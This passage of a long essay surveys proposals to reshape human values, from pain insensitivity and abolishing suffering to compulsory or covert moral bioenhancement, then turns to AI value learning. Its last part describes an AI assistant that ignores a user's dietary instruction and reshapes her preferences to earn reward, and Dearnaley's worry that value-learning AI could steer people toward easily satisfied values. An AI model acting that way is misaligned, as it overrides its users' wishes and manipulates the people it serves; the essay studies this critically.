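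The researchers found that she has a common variant of FAAH, a gene for an enzyme that breaks down anandamide. The body produces anandamide, which acts on the same receptors as cannabis. She also lacks about 8,000 letters of DNA near that gene, including the start of a second gene that the researchers named FAAH-OUT. Her blood contained about 70 percent more anandamide than the average for four other people. Her mother and daughter, who have the full stretch of DNA, feel pain normally. Her son has the same deletion but not the common variant, and he reports partial insensitivity to pain.

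Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, removed the same stretch of DNA from one of the two copies in human cells, and FAAH activity fell by about half. This supports the proposed mechanism but can't show that it explains the patient's temperament. Alexander (2024), in *Profile: The Far Out Initiative*, relays some evidence against it from a Twitter user, who found a few people in the UK Biobank, a large medical database, with the same pattern of mutations but no unusual resistance to pain. That analysis is informal and involves very few people, but a few counterexamples matter when the original finding rests mainly on one patient.

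Alexander's profile names her as Jo Cameron and describes a life with much of what Pearce promises. She taught children with special needs, was known for her patience, attends political protests and cries at sad films. After her first husband killed himself, she returned to work the day after the funeral, explaining that when you can no longer help one person you have to help the others. Some people will admire this, while others will see it as the loss they fear.

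But Cameron doesn't quite match Pearce's specification. She often noticed burns only when she smelled her flesh burning, and her hip joint degenerated badly without hurting. Any dips in her well-being did not replace pain as a warning. She also reports long-standing memory lapses. Alexander writes that her wounds heal without scars, but Habib and colleagues found multiple scars on her arms and hands.

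If these accounts are right, her case shows that someone can be kind, competent and engaged with less suffering than usual, but not how often such a life turns out well. Researchers met her when she was 66, and would never have met someone with the same mutations who died in childhood from an unnoticed injury. She has also spent her life among people who feel pain and fear, including the doctors who recognised how damaged her joints were. Nobody knows how a society made up only of people like her would handle danger.

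The Far Out Initiative, an organisation founded in 2023 with Pearce's involvement, hoped to reproduce Cameron's biology in adults and livestock. The Far Out Initiative's *An Update [May/3/2026], Companion to The Paradise Engineering Manifesto and The Correction* (2026) announces that it has dropped that programme. The organisation cites a Pfizer drug that raised anandamide about tenfold but gave people with osteoarthritis no meaningful pain relief. It also argues that Cameron's genes influenced her brain throughout its development, so treating adults could not recreate the result. The page is an appeal for funds and presents the reversal as a sign of honesty, but an organisation has little reason to invent the failure of its main project. If the developmental argument is correct, adults could choose this change only for their children, not for themselves.

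### An alien offer and a survey

*Three Worlds Collide* (Yudkowsky, 2009), a story well known in the AI alignment community, presents a similar proposal as an ultimatum. A human spaceship meets two alien species. The Babyeaters eat most of their own conscious children and consider this the essence of morality. The more powerful Super Happy People are about as horrified by human pain as humans are by the eating of children. They plan to change all three species. Humans would lose the capacity for pain and several other kinds of distress and, as part of the compromise, would acquire the custom of eating infants that are not yet conscious.

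In the "Normal Ending", humanity accepts the aliens' offer. In the "True Ending", members of the crew blow up a star to cut the aliens off from the rest of humanity, killing about 15 billion people who live near it. According to All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, a page on a fan-written wiki, one of the most common reactions is that the Normal Ending was better, apparently the reverse of what Yudkowsky intended. A reader could hold that view without wanting to abolish suffering, if they think refusing the offer isn't worth 15 billion deaths. Another could prefer the True Ending because of the infants. The story is useful mainly for showing how an offer one species makes out of compassion can look like conquest to another.

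Scott Alexander tried to measure one part of the disagreement in *Survey Results: Suffering Vs. Oblivion* (2016). He asked followers on Twitter and Tumblr whether they would rather work as a McDonald's cashier for 16 hours a day until death, with no days off, or die painlessly at once. He also asked them to choose between a mostly unhappy life to the age of 120 and ten happy years. He told respondents to ignore effects on other people and choose what was best for themselves. Alexander reports that the 1,090 respondents were split, with strong feelings on both sides.

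In one question, people said how certain they would need to be of going to heaven before they preferred a world with heaven and hell to one where death is the end. Complete certainty was required by 320 people, while 69 would prefer the world with heaven and hell even if they were certain to go to hell, and the rest gave answers in between. Some of the 69 may have been joking or imagining a mild hell, but the wide range of answers suggests that people really differ over how much suffering it takes to outweigh existence.

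Alexander had expected respondents to have a general tendency to prefer either suffering or oblivion across the questions. Their answers correlated only weakly, and he did not correct for the number of comparisons he made. Happier respondents were slightly more willing to choose suffering over oblivion. Views on whether it is good to create new beings were almost unrelated to answers to most of the other questions. An AI that learned someone's answer to the cashier question could therefore infer little about their answers to the others.

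The respondents were volunteers who followed one blogger, so the results are weak evidence about people in general. Several complained that the wording was unclear, for example about how unhappy a mostly unhappy life would be. Most importantly, the survey asked when death is better than suffering, whereas Pearce proposes a life without suffering. A person who would choose the cashier's job over death might still be glad to have the job made pleasant. The survey is relevant to his plan mainly because people who think terrible suffering outweighs almost anything have reason to accept a larger risk that the redesign goes wrong.

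### "You'll be glad we did it"

Supporters of the redesign can argue that its opponents object to a life they have never experienced. Once they experience it, the argument goes, they will approve, and nobody will be left who wishes things had gone otherwise. Parents reason in a similar way when they make a reluctant child learn to read.

L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) explains why such a change is hard to assess in advance. Paul calls an experience transformative when it teaches people something they could not have learned any other way and also changes what they care about most. Her main example is the chance to become a vampire. All your friends have done it, and they say that life is wonderful now and that no human could understand. You can't imagine the new life well enough to judge it. Your friends' enthusiasm doesn't settle whether you should join them either,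 because they are judging with the values of vampires.

In standard decision theory, people estimate how much they would value each outcome, weight it by its probability, and choose the option with the highest expected value. Paul argues that people can't do this properly for a transformative choice if they insist on imagining what the outcome would be like for them. She suggests they instead ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like. A person can reasonably answer yes for themselves, but if the change applied to everyone, people who want to find out would also be choosing for people who don't.

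Jo Cameron can't solve the problem by telling us what her life is like. She has always been this way, so she is no better placed than we are to compare her life with an ordinary one. The best witnesses would be people who had lived in both conditions and remembered both.

Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, replied to Paul that not knowing how much you will value something is one more kind of uncertainty, and that you can reduce it with evidence about how similar people fared. You still have to decide which values to use when yours will change. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes using a weighted average of the values of your past, present and future selves. He compares this to a group decision in which the members are the same person at different times.

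In the running example, each opponent rates the change at −60 by their earlier values and +100 by their later ones. If *w* is the later values' share of the weight, the combined rating is −60(1 − *w*) + 100*w*, which is positive when *w* is above 0.375. A 40-year-old opponent who expected to live another 40 years and gave every year equal weight would set *w* at 0.5. The combined rating would be +20, and Pettigrew's method would favour the change despite the person's objection. If the redesign also let people live for centuries, the later values would get an even larger share of the weight.

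Pettigrew's theory is about individuals choosing for themselves, and extending it to a population creates a further conflict. If everyone sets *w* at 0.2, each opponent's combined rating is −28, so all 45 still have reason to refuse. But across the whole population, the earlier ratings total −1,600 and the later ones +10,000, so the weighted total is −1,280 + 2,000 = +720. This positive total supports the change, even though 45 people would reject it after taking their future approval into account. Pettigrew leaves people considerable freedom in choosing their weights, so his theory would not require an opponent to use 0.5 instead of 0.2. How an AI might use a formal rule to choose between earlier and later values is a further problem.

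### Adaptive preferences

Philosophers and economists have long studied people who come to approve of conditions that others consider bad for them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster analysed the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. He called such preferences adaptive, because the fox now wants only what it can get. He distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic or Buddhist might.

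The economist Amartya Sen used the same idea to argue against measuring welfare by satisfaction. He cited a survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, in which widows were much less likely than widowers to report poor health, although widows were a particularly deprived group. Sen argued that people with little hope of improvement learn not to complain, so their satisfaction can result from deprivation.

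However, it would be wrong to dismiss every preference that adapts to circumstances. Elizabeth Barnes argued in "Disability and Adaptive Preference" (2009) that non-disabled people often discount disabled people's accounts of their own lives as mere adaptation. Many disabled people report that their lives are good and that they do not wish to be different. Calling this adaptation assumes that disability is bad, which is the point in dispute. An opponent of Pearce's plan could make the same mistake by dismissing redesigned people's contentment merely because the opponent would not want their life.

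Elster offered one test for telling the cases apart. If a person is free to do something else and still wants what they have, a lack of alternatives can't explain the want. If someone lowered the branch and the fox ate the grapes, the fox would fail this test. But a wireheaded person with an off switch within reach would pass, even though the implant had removed every wish to use the switch. Elster was mainly concerned with people whose options are limited, and his test doesn't detect deliberate changes to what a person wants.

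Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) relies on an idea of human flourishing instead. Khader treats a preference as suspect when it conflicts with basic flourishing, it formed under bad conditions, and the person would probably give it up under better ones. This test works fairly well for hunger or violence, since nearly everyone agrees that they damage a life. It helps less with Pearce's proposal, because the dispute is partly about whether a life above +70 is flourishing.

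### A change that makes people approve of anything

If later approval were enough to justify a change, a government could cut off everyone's left hand and justify it by handing out a drug whose only effect was to make people approve of whatever happened just before they took it. It could justify giving everyone a useless tattoo or forbidding all music in the same way.

Approval is evidence that a change was good only if people would be less likely to approve of a bad one. Suppose that 90 percent of people approve of good changes and 30 percent approve of bad ones. By Bayes' rule, one person's approval then triples the odds that the change was good. With the drug, everyone approves either way, so their approval leaves the odds unchanged, even if we ask all eight billion people.

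The drug is also a problem for weighted averages. If an opponent rates the change −60 beforehand and *L* afterwards, Pettigrew's method favours it whenever *w*, the weight on the later rating, is above 60/(60 + *L*). That threshold is 37.5 percent at *L* = 100, 5.7 percent at *L* = 1,000 and about 1 percent at *L* = 6,000. Someone who could make people enthusiastic enough could get any change approved, as long as people's later values had some weight. A cap on ratings would limit this but would not distinguish real benefits from manufactured enthusiasm.

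Pearce's supporters can fairly reply that nobody's present values are independent of such causes either. Evolution and upbringing produced our attachment to ordinary life, and natural selection favoured whatever spread our genes, whether or not it was good for us. On this view, the 45 opponents are also reporting values that evolution and upbringing gave them. This weakens the opponents' claim to know what is good, but it doesn't make the later values more reliable or answer anyone who objects to having their values replaced without permission.

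People's approval after a change is evidence in its favour only if they are still capable of disapproving. Researchers could test this by including some harmful changes in a trial and seeing whether participants notice. Participants should also know, preferably from memory, what they lost and how the change affected their judgement. Being able to reverse the change helps only if some of them could come to want to. Even if all these conditions are met, later approval is not consent, which people have to give beforehand. A surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient wrongs them, even if the patient is sincerely grateful a year later.

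Pearce's own treatment for depression comes close to meeting all these conditions. According to Alexander, Pearce relieved a severe depression with selegiline. He chose the drug, can remember life without it, and can presumably stop taking it. It has not made him approve of everything, since he still describes life on Earth as "evil beyond belief". His approval of the drug is therefore good evidence that it helped him.

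A universal redesign could satisfy some of the same conditions. People whose well-being still varied might keep enough judgement to criticise the change, which uniformly blissful people could not do. But someone whose worst day is better than our best might find it very hard to regret anything. People born with the change would have no earlier life to remember and no earlier wishes for anyone to override.

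For them, the promise that they would be glad is especially weak. In a 2009 paper on "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning, Elizabeth Harman pointed out that people can reasonably be glad of the lives they have even if those lives were not the better option. Parents who leave a deaf baby deaf may be right that he will grow up glad of it, because he will love the life he has. But he might have been equally glad if they had chosen the opposite. Most children born with ordinary feelings also grow up glad to be alive, so parents choosing between such a child and one designed not to suffer could expect either to be glad.

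## Making everyone more moral by medical or genetic means

Unlike Pearce's redesign, which would change how people feel, other proposals would change how people treat each other. Moral enhancement means giving people better motives or getting them to behave better. Parents, schools and religions have always tried to do this. Moral bioenhancement would do it with drugs, gene editing or other biological methods. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu called for it in a 2008 paper, and argued that it should be compulsory if anyone develops a safe and effective method.

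### The case for treating everyone

In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) restate their argument in reply to a critic. For most of history, people lived in small groups and could affect only their immediate surroundings. Human moral psychology evolved under those conditions, so our sense of justice is largely limited to our own group. But technology has made our actions far more powerful. In the mid-twentieth century, a few states became able to destroy the world with nuclear weapons. Biological weapons and other new technologies may give millions of people the same power this century.

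The argument relies on the claim that causing great harm is easier than doing equally great good. Most drivers could kill several people on any given day by steering into a crowd, but very few ever get the chance to save that many. Persson and Savulescu compare a human life to a house of cards, which needs nearly all its cards to stay up but falls if someone removes one. They call an act "Ultimate Harm" if it makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. No one could do as much good, because no single act could guarantee that worthwhile life continues forever.

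Persson and Savulescu doubt that education can reduce the danger in time. They argue that morality has improved very little since Confucius, Buddha and Socrates, compared with technology. Teaching people what is right also doesn't ensure that they do it, since many already know and lack the motivation. They therefore want to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice directly. They think both have a biological basis, partly because identical twins resemble each other in these traits. The twin evidence is weak support for a treatment, because a trait can be partly inherited without anyone knowing how to change it. Persson and Savulescu acknowledge that suitable techniques may arrive too late.

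The programme would have to be universal because a voluntary one would leave some dangerous people untreated. Suppose one person in ten million would destroy humanity if they could. That is 800 people in a population of eight billion. If 90 percent of humanity volunteered for a perfect treatment, and the dangerous people volunteered at the same rate as everyone else, 80 of them would remain. In reality, more would probably remain, because the people who should worry us most have no interest in becoming better, as Parker Crutchfield points out in *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert* (2019).

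Other threats, such as climate change and antibiotic resistance, come partly from widespread apathy. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement*, a philosophical paper from 2020, argues by analogy with herd immunity that treating enough people could reduce the danger, so the programme need not be universal or compulsory. This argument is most plausible for threats that come from apathy, so the case for treating everyone depends mainly on the danger of a lone attacker.

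The philosopher John Harris objects to that case in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010). He notes that even a universal treatment would only reduce malevolence, while Persson and Savulescu stress that a single malevolent person could be enough. In the example above, a compulsory treatment that worked on 90 percent of people would leave the same 80 attackers as the voluntary one. It would also do little about accidents caused by incompetence, or about asteroids. Harris would rather improve people's intelligence, which could help with all of these. Persson and Savulescu reply that we can pursue both.

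This argument differs from the case for universal pleasure because the main benefit is everyone's safety. In the running example, the 100 people's earlier ratings of the change total −1,600, so adding more than 16 points per person would make the total positive. Suppose those ratings left out the risk of extinction, which everyone rates at −10,000. A programme that lowered the probability of extinction by more than 0.16 percentage points would then pass, although 45 people would still object strongly to being changed.

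Crutchfield calls the cost of ultimate harm "indefinitely high", and concludes that no sacrifice needed to prevent it could be too great. Taken literally, this would justify compulsion however small the risk. But Crutchfield also thinks that a 0.1 percent chance of ultimate harm would probably be too low to justify starting a programme. If so, the cost is not unlimited, and the argument needs an estimate of how much the treatment would reduce the risk.

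### The freedom to do wrong

Harris's best-known objection comes from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made humans "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall." Harris argues that a good act is a choice only if the person could have acted badly, and that "there is no virtue in doing what you must." He also thinks wickedness and virtue depend on the same emotions. Someone who felt no strong aversion to a person who had tortured their family, for example, would be missing something that morality needs. A treatment would have to remove bad aversions without removing this one, and Harris doubts that any could be so precise.

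Persson and Savulescu answer that treated people would be like the kindest people alive today, who find cruelty psychologically impossible but are not robots. They add that the treatment wouldn't take away our freedom, whether or not our choices are fully determined. If our choices are fully determined and we are free anyway, the treatment only changes which choices we are determined to make. If they are not fully determined, the treatment can't fully control them. This is a good answer to the claim that treated people would have no free will. But it would apply equally to a drug that made people cruel or obedient, so it can't show that anyone may give such a drug to an unwilling person.

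Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, borrow a thought experiment from Harry Frankfurt to argue that virtue doesn't require the ability to do wrong. In it, a mechanism in your brain would force you to decide rightly if you were about to decide wrongly. You decide rightly for your own reasons, so it never switches on. You could not have done otherwise, but you seem to deserve as much praise as someone without the mechanism.

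Persson and Savulescu also imagine a "God Machine", a computer that monitors every mind. When someone is about to decide to murder, torture or rape someone else, it changes their mind or makes them forget the idea, without their noticing. It ignores lesser wrongs such as petty theft. Harris compares living under it to selling oneself into slavery. Persson and Savulescu think it is closer to living under laws, although they admit that people can break laws. They consider the loss of freedom small compared with the suffering of the victims.

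The machine leaves the would-be murderer's motives unchanged until it intervenes, so it is not itself a form of moral enhancement. But it shows how well-meaning people could cause lock-in. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review which acts the machine prevents, but some acts, such as killing innocent people against their will, would stay on the list permanently. The machine would intervene if members were about to remove them. If a permanent entry were badly drafted, the machine would therefore change the minds of legislators who tried to correct it.

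Robert Sparrow, another critic, is more concerned with who holds the power. Sparrow's *Better living through chemistry* relies on freedom as non-domination, the view that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere with them at will, even if the interference never happens. On this view, the idle mechanism in Frankfurt's example still matters if another person installed it and controls the settings. Harris writes that he would not wish to give up freedom for survival. Many people would disagree, and a universal programme would impose one answer on everyone.

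### Doing it in secret

Crutchfield argues that if moral bioenhancement should be compulsory, it should also be covert, with only a few people knowing about it. Doctors might give it to children along with their vaccinations, without telling the children or their parents. Other possible routes are the public water supply and the ventilation of public buildings.

Crutchfield treats the programme as a public health measure, like quarantine, and compares secret and open versions by the values that public health officials usually consider. Crutchfield argues that fewer people would avoid a secret treatment, so it would be more likely to prevent ultimate harm. Nobody would have to be fined or imprisoned for refusing, and rich people couldn't buy their way out. Crutchfield concedes that an open programme would be better for transparency and solidarity, and perhaps for trust, and that a secret one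 might destabilise society if it were exposed.

Crutchfield also thinks secrecy would respect people's autonomy better than openness would, because people who know that a drug produced their new values may find it hard to accept those values as their own.

Zambrano, in *Covert moral bioenhancement, public health, and autonomy*, questions whether the norms of public health apply here and argues that autonomy favours an open programme. Crutchfield rejects both criticisms in *It is better to be ignorant of our moral enhancement* (2019). Zambrano has the better case on autonomy. Crutchfield's argument concerns whether people feel that their values are their own, but people can lose autonomy without noticing, just as a bank customer who never discovers a theft still has less money. Secrecy would also make mistakes harder to find. If the substance left one child in a thousand unable to stand up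 to bullies, the children's doctors would have no reason to connect the cases.

Someone who accepts the rest of the reasoning but finds secret treatment unacceptable should reject compulsory treatment too. Crutchfield recognises this in the 2019 paper but defends a programme that is both compulsory and covert in *Moral Enhancement and the Public Good* (2021). In the running example, such a programme would treat all 100 people without asking them, including the 55 who would have said yes.

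### What drugs have done so far

Sparrow observes in *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement* that advocates extrapolate from a small number of drug studies. Some of the best known concern serotonin, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells. In 2010, Molly Crockett and colleagues gave healthy volunteers citalopram, an antidepressant that increases serotonin's effects, and compared it with a placebo and another drug. Volunteers on citalopram were less willing to approve of killing one person to save several others when the killing was emotionally vivid. They also rejected fewer unfair offers in a game where a rejection costs both players money.

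In a 2015 experiment on 175 volunteers, which also tested a dopamine drug, Crockett and colleagues let people give up money to prevent painful electric shocks to themselves or a stranger. People on a placebo paid about 35 pence per shock to spare themselves and 44 pence to spare a stranger. On citalopram, they paid about 60 and 73 pence. This looks like a moral improvement, but the earlier results are harder to judge. A utilitarian would say that someone who becomes less willing to sacrifice one person to save five has become less moral, while many other people would say the opposite. Someone who accepts unfair offers is being kinder to the other player but doing less to enforce fairness. Altruism and justice, which Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen together, may therefore sometimes conflict.

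The evidence that oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and bonding, increases trust has weakened. In a 2005 study by Michael Kosfeld and colleagues, 13 of 29 men who inhaled it entrusted a stranger with the maximum sum, compared with 6 of 29 who inhaled a placebo. Carolyn Declerck and colleagues repeated the experiment with 677 men in 2020 and found no effect on trust under the original conditions. Carsten De Dreu and colleagues reported in 2011 that oxytocin made Dutch men favour their own group, which is the kind of bias Persson and Savulescu want to weaken. In one test, men who had taken it were more willing to sacrifice a man with an Arab or German name than one with a Dutch name to save five others.

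*Better living through chemistry* argues that MDMA (ecstasy) encourages compassion but can make people behave worse when they need to follow abstract principles or help people far away. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* concludes that brain stimulation is likely to improve only particular abilities, and that the effects are not always desirable. More empathy, for example, could lead people to treat their own group better but retaliate more harshly against outsiders. Persson and Savulescu reply that sympathy needs sound judgement to direct it. If so, a treatment that increased only sympathy might not reduce the danger that led them to propose moral enhancement.

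Interest has since spread to psychedelic drugs. *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers*, published in January 2025, sets out a plan for reviewing the ethical arguments for and against using them to make people more moral. The review will not test whether the drugs work. Kudlek (2022), in *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement*, found no consensus on any relevant aspect of the debate, including which features an enhancement should have.

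Even a treatment that worked might attract few volunteers. In 2008, Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin asked young, healthy people which traits they would take a drug to improve. They were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to who they are than less fundamental ones such as memory. Only about one in ten would take a drug to become kinder or more empathetic. They were more interested when advertising described a drug as enabling them to be themselves than when it described the drug as improving them.

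Both sides can cite the survey. If so few people want to become kinder, a voluntary programme will miss most of the population, and a compulsory one will override most people's wishes. But the respondents were considering their own lives and had no reason to think humanity's survival was at stake. Some may also have felt they were already kind enough and that other people needed the drug more.

### Two genetic examples

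Roger Dearnaley, an AI engineer, uses two hypothetical examples to explore what a very capable AI might do with human nature. The first concerns psychopathy, a condition marked by a lack of empathy and remorse. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that it is mainly genetic, that it affects 2 to 4 percent of people, and that editing an infant's genes could prevent it but treating adults would be too late.

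Many psychopaths see their lack of conscience as an advantage and would not want to lose it. They would not want everyone else to become like them either, since they benefit from living among trusting people. A society of only psychopaths with modern weapons would probably not last long. The choice is therefore between keeping the present mixture and letting psychopathy disappear over a few generations. Dearnaley expects an AI that acts on human values to choose the second, with the support of a large majority. He agrees with that choice but feels squeamish about it, and calls it a "final solution" to stress how drastic it is.

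In a population of 100 with three psychopaths, the change would win a vote by 97 to 3. If each supporter rated it at +20, each of the three opponents would have to rate it below about −647 for the total of the ratings made before the change to be negative. Only a rule requiring unanimity would reliably protect them. Once the last psychopath had died, no one would hold their values, so an AI that rechecked what humans want would find even stronger support for its decision.

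In the other cases so far, most of the people who object would be changed themselves. Here the adult psychopaths would keep their values for life, and the children born in their place would be the ones who approve. People disagree about whether this wrongs anyone. Parents have no general right to children who share their values, and potential victims have a strong interest in safety. But a majority that could remove one disturbing minority this way could also remove others, including minorities that are merely unpopular.

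His other example is that people in wartime often come to see the enemy as less than human, which makes killing easier. Gene editing might one day remove this capacity, but any country that kept it would have a military advantage over those that gave it up. Dearnaley therefore suggests a modified version, in which people could dehumanise a group only after clear evidence that the group had done so first. If everyone had the modification, nobody would start dehumanising others unless there was a serious misunderstanding or a successful disinformation campaign.

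That exception may be larger than it looks, because war propaganda very often claims that the other side started the war. The modified humans would be safer only if they were also good at recognising lies. Still, this change would probably attract more support than the first, because it would single out no minority and most people in peacetime already condemn the trait it would remove. Some might vote against it because they fear their country could not defend itself, or because they don't want anyone to edit their moral feelings, even the ones they are ashamed of.

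### Judging the change afterwards

Moral enhancement would alter the moral judgement people use to decide whether the enhancement was right. Unlike wireheaded people, who might stop caring about the question, morally altered people would still care and could give careful reasons for their answer, but the treatment would have shaped which reasons they found convincing. If one programme made people more compassionate and another made people more obedient to authority, the first group would be glad to have become less callous and the second would be glad to have become less selfish and rebellious, so their later approval would not show which programme was better.

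The problem also arises before the change. *Moral Enhancement Won't Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To* (Andersson, 2014) argues that the people who would run the programme share the moral defects it is meant to cure. If humans are too biased towards their own group to handle powerful technology, the same bias could affect which traits they choose to strengthen. A European government with this technology in 1700 might well have used it to instil piety and deference to the king.

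Persson and Savulescu partly answer this objection by saying that most people's main moral defect is in their motivation. Someone may sincerely believe that they ought to help the global poor but not feel enough sympathy to do it. If a drug strengthened the sympathy and left the belief alone, the person could judge the result by a standard they already held. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, discusses this distinction between improving morality and making people more motivated to be moral. If motivation could be strengthened without changing moral beliefs, the objection would be much weaker. But citalopram changed which acts people judged to be permissible as well as what they were willing to pay, so strengthening a motive may also change moral beliefs.

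Schaefer, in *Direct vs. Indirect Moral Enhancement*, instead proposes making people more reliable at reaching correct moral conclusions, without deciding in advance what those are. This indirect enhancement differs from direct enhancement, which gives people particular ideas, motives or behaviour. Drawing on John Stuart Mill, Schaefer argues that disagreement is valuable and that directly enhancing large numbers of people would threaten it. Better reasoning could let people discover that the enhancement's designers were wrong. But it would not stop an attacker who reasons well and wants to cause harm, so it fits poorly with the argument for making enhancement compulsory.

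A universal programme would also leave no untreated people to notice changes that treated people had come to see as normal. Starting with volunteers would preserve that check for a time, and could show whether the volunteers behave better towards strangers by standards everyone agreed on in advance.

### Drugs and inherited changes

The effects of drugs are much easier to reverse than those of genetic changes. Citalopram leaves the body within a couple of weeks, and a person who stops taking such a drug can compare both conditions from memory. A government could withdraw a drug that had bad effects, but an interruption in supply would also bring back people's earlier values, even if they didn't want them back.

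People might never use the option to stop, just as they might never use the off switch on the wireheading implant. Someone who became more compassionate by taking a pill might think it wrong to stop, and refuse to. Regular breaks, agreed before anyone started, would let people judge the treatment by their old values. But if the programme existed to prevent attacks, its supporters would consider every break dangerous.

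Genetic changes offer fewer chances to reconsider. In one version of Dearnaley's psychopathy example, doctors would edit each affected infant in a way that the child would not pass on. The original genes would remain in the population, so a later generation could reverse the change by no longer editing infants. In the other version, doctors would change the inherited genes until the old variants disappeared. Scientists could keep a record of the lost DNA and restore it, but someone would have to argue for bringing psychopaths back into the world.

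## An AI that learns human values and can also change them

In the cases so far, people propose changing human values because they think the change would be good. An AI could make the same changes to earn reward. If its developers reward it for satisfying whatever people want, it can earn that reward either by giving people what they want or by getting them to want something easier to provide.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant was rewarded in training for her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health earned more reward than continually encouraging her to eat well. It therefore ignores her instruction and supports her old habits. Alice ends up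 sincerely satisfied, though she would have been horrified by this outcome when she gave the instruction.

This can happen without anyone intending to manipulate Alice. Training favours whatever raises her satisfaction, which depends partly on how much she worries about her health. Universal wireheading would be the extreme case, since people who want nothing but the pleasure from an implant are very easy to satisfy.

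### Dearnaley's argument about value learning

Roger Dearnaley's examples of psychopathy and war are part of a longer argument about AI that can change the values it is meant to learn. A value learner aims, roughly, to make the world as good as possible by human values, whatever those are. But human values depend partly on upbringing, culture and technology, and a powerful AI would influence all of these. It could therefore meet its goal by leading people towards any of a wide range of values and then satisfying those, and the goal doesn't determine which values it should choose.

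Dearnaley thinks an AI that changes human values keeps its own goal, so a well-known argument in AI safety offers no protection against it. The argument is that an agent with a fixed goal has a reason not to change that goal, because its future self would then be worse at achieving it. Gandhi, for example, would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. Dearnaley compares the AI to a person whose goal is to wear the latest fashions, and who buys new clothes every year without changing that goal. If that person could also influence fashion, they would have a reason to promote clothes that are cheap and easy to find. The AI would have a similar reason to promote values that are simple and easy to satisfy.

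How far an AI could shift human values depends on how much those values can change. Religions have tried for thousands of years to make people more honest and more faithful to their spouses, with mixed results. Cultures have also changed in different directions, so the changes partly cancel out in a worldwide average. Dearnaley expects both limits to weaken as cultures become more alike, and gene editing and brain implants could eventually make almost any change possible.

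One apparent solution is for the AI to follow the values humans would have had without its influence. Dearnaley accepts part of this. An AI could ignore values produced by damaging people, such as by terrifying them, lying to them or addicting them to a drug. He would include wireheading, because it incapacitates people, although a hedonist might deny that this is damage. But this rule excludes only the crudest methods. Everyone grows up in some culture, and no particular upbringing produces true human values. The best candidate Dearnaley can think of is life in a Stone Age band of hunter-gatherers, which would leave people with no informed opinion on most of the choices an AI would face.

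It is also unclear what people would want if AI did not exist. Even simple chess programs have changed how people think about chess, and more capable systems will affect nearly everything. An AI could try to imagine a world that had banned AI, but people in that world would be unusually cautious, since they chose the ban.

Another option is to freeze human values as they were just before the arrival of superhuman AI. The internet would provide plenty of evidence about them. But people in the 2020s have had little reason to think carefully about redesigning their own minds, and freezing their values would also preserve their prejudices. Averaging values over a longer period would only slow the change. A rule strong enough to last would also have to bind later generations even if they came to reject it, so people who had died could permanently block changes that living people wanted.

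Dearnaley tentatively proposes a compromise in which the AI would satisfy the values people hold at the time, ignore those produced by damage, and use humanity's evolved instincts to break ties. It would count a genetic change to people's values only if the altered humans could still survive with Stone Age technology at least as well as unaltered ones. Removing psychopathy would fail this test, because psychopaths could reappear and prosper among trusting people. The AI would therefore have to keep giving weight to what psychopaths want, even after the last one had died. The modified capacity to dehumanise enemies would pass, because Dearnaley expects groups with it to outcompete groups without it.

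If the change in the running example were wireheading, this proposal would discard the later ratings of +100 and keep the earlier total of −1,600, which is the result the opponents want. But the test for genetic changes measures whether people could survive, which is a poor guide to whether their values are good. A change that made people more ruthless might pass it easily.

### Endless drift

Dearnaley returned to the problem in 2026 with a different worry. He compared an AI that follows human values to a self-driving car that goes wherever a weather vane on its own bonnet points. The car's movement turns the vane, which then changes the car's direction. In the same way, people would use AI to change themselves, the AI would adopt their new values, and those values would lead to further changes. A majority might approve of every step, yet the result could be one that nobody alive today would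 recognise as human or consider worthwhile.

The steps need not be large. Suppose each generation keeps 95 percent of the previous generation's values and replaces the rest at random. Each generation would find its children's values familiar, but after 50 generations only about 8 percent of the original values would remain. Dearnaley thinks human values can vary in roughly a billion ways, so random changes would be very unlikely to bring people back to where they started. He puts the chance of such an outcome at roughly 50 percent. Although drift is the opposite of lock-in, he expects it to end in lock-in eventually, when people happen to reach a set of values that resists further change.

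Readers raised several objections in the comments. One reader argued that an aligned AI would know that people are often unsure what they want, and would not simply go along with their current wishes. Dearnaley replied that he had already assumed an AI that studies human values with superhuman skill. Such an AI might understand perfectly what people want now and what they would want after a change, but it would still need a way to choose between the two.

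Another commenter asked what would cause the drift. If people change their values only because they notice inconsistencies or face social pressure, the changes should stop once those causes run out. This is plausible for changes that come from argument, but less so for changes that come from fashion or from people editing their own desires.

A third commenter distinguished terminal values, which people hold for their own sake, from instrumental values, which depend on beliefs about the world. For example, someone who thinks a group of people is subhuman may meet some of them, realise the mistake and start to care about them. The person has corrected a factual error, but their terminal value is still human happiness. The commenter thought rational agents should not change their terminal values when they learn new facts, and that an AI should therefore lock in terminal values at once. But someone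 would first have to identify those values, and the disagreement over wireheading is partly about whether anything except pleasure has value for its own sake.

The same commenter pointed out that a very intelligent AI would foresee the drift and could prevent it. At the very least, it could cure some diseases, stop people from building other superhuman AIs, and then switch itself off. An AI that judged the future by people's present values would have a reason to do this, because it would rate the drift as a disaster, but one that judged each stage by the values people held at the time would rate every stage highly and have no reason to intervene.

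### A decision process in which values change

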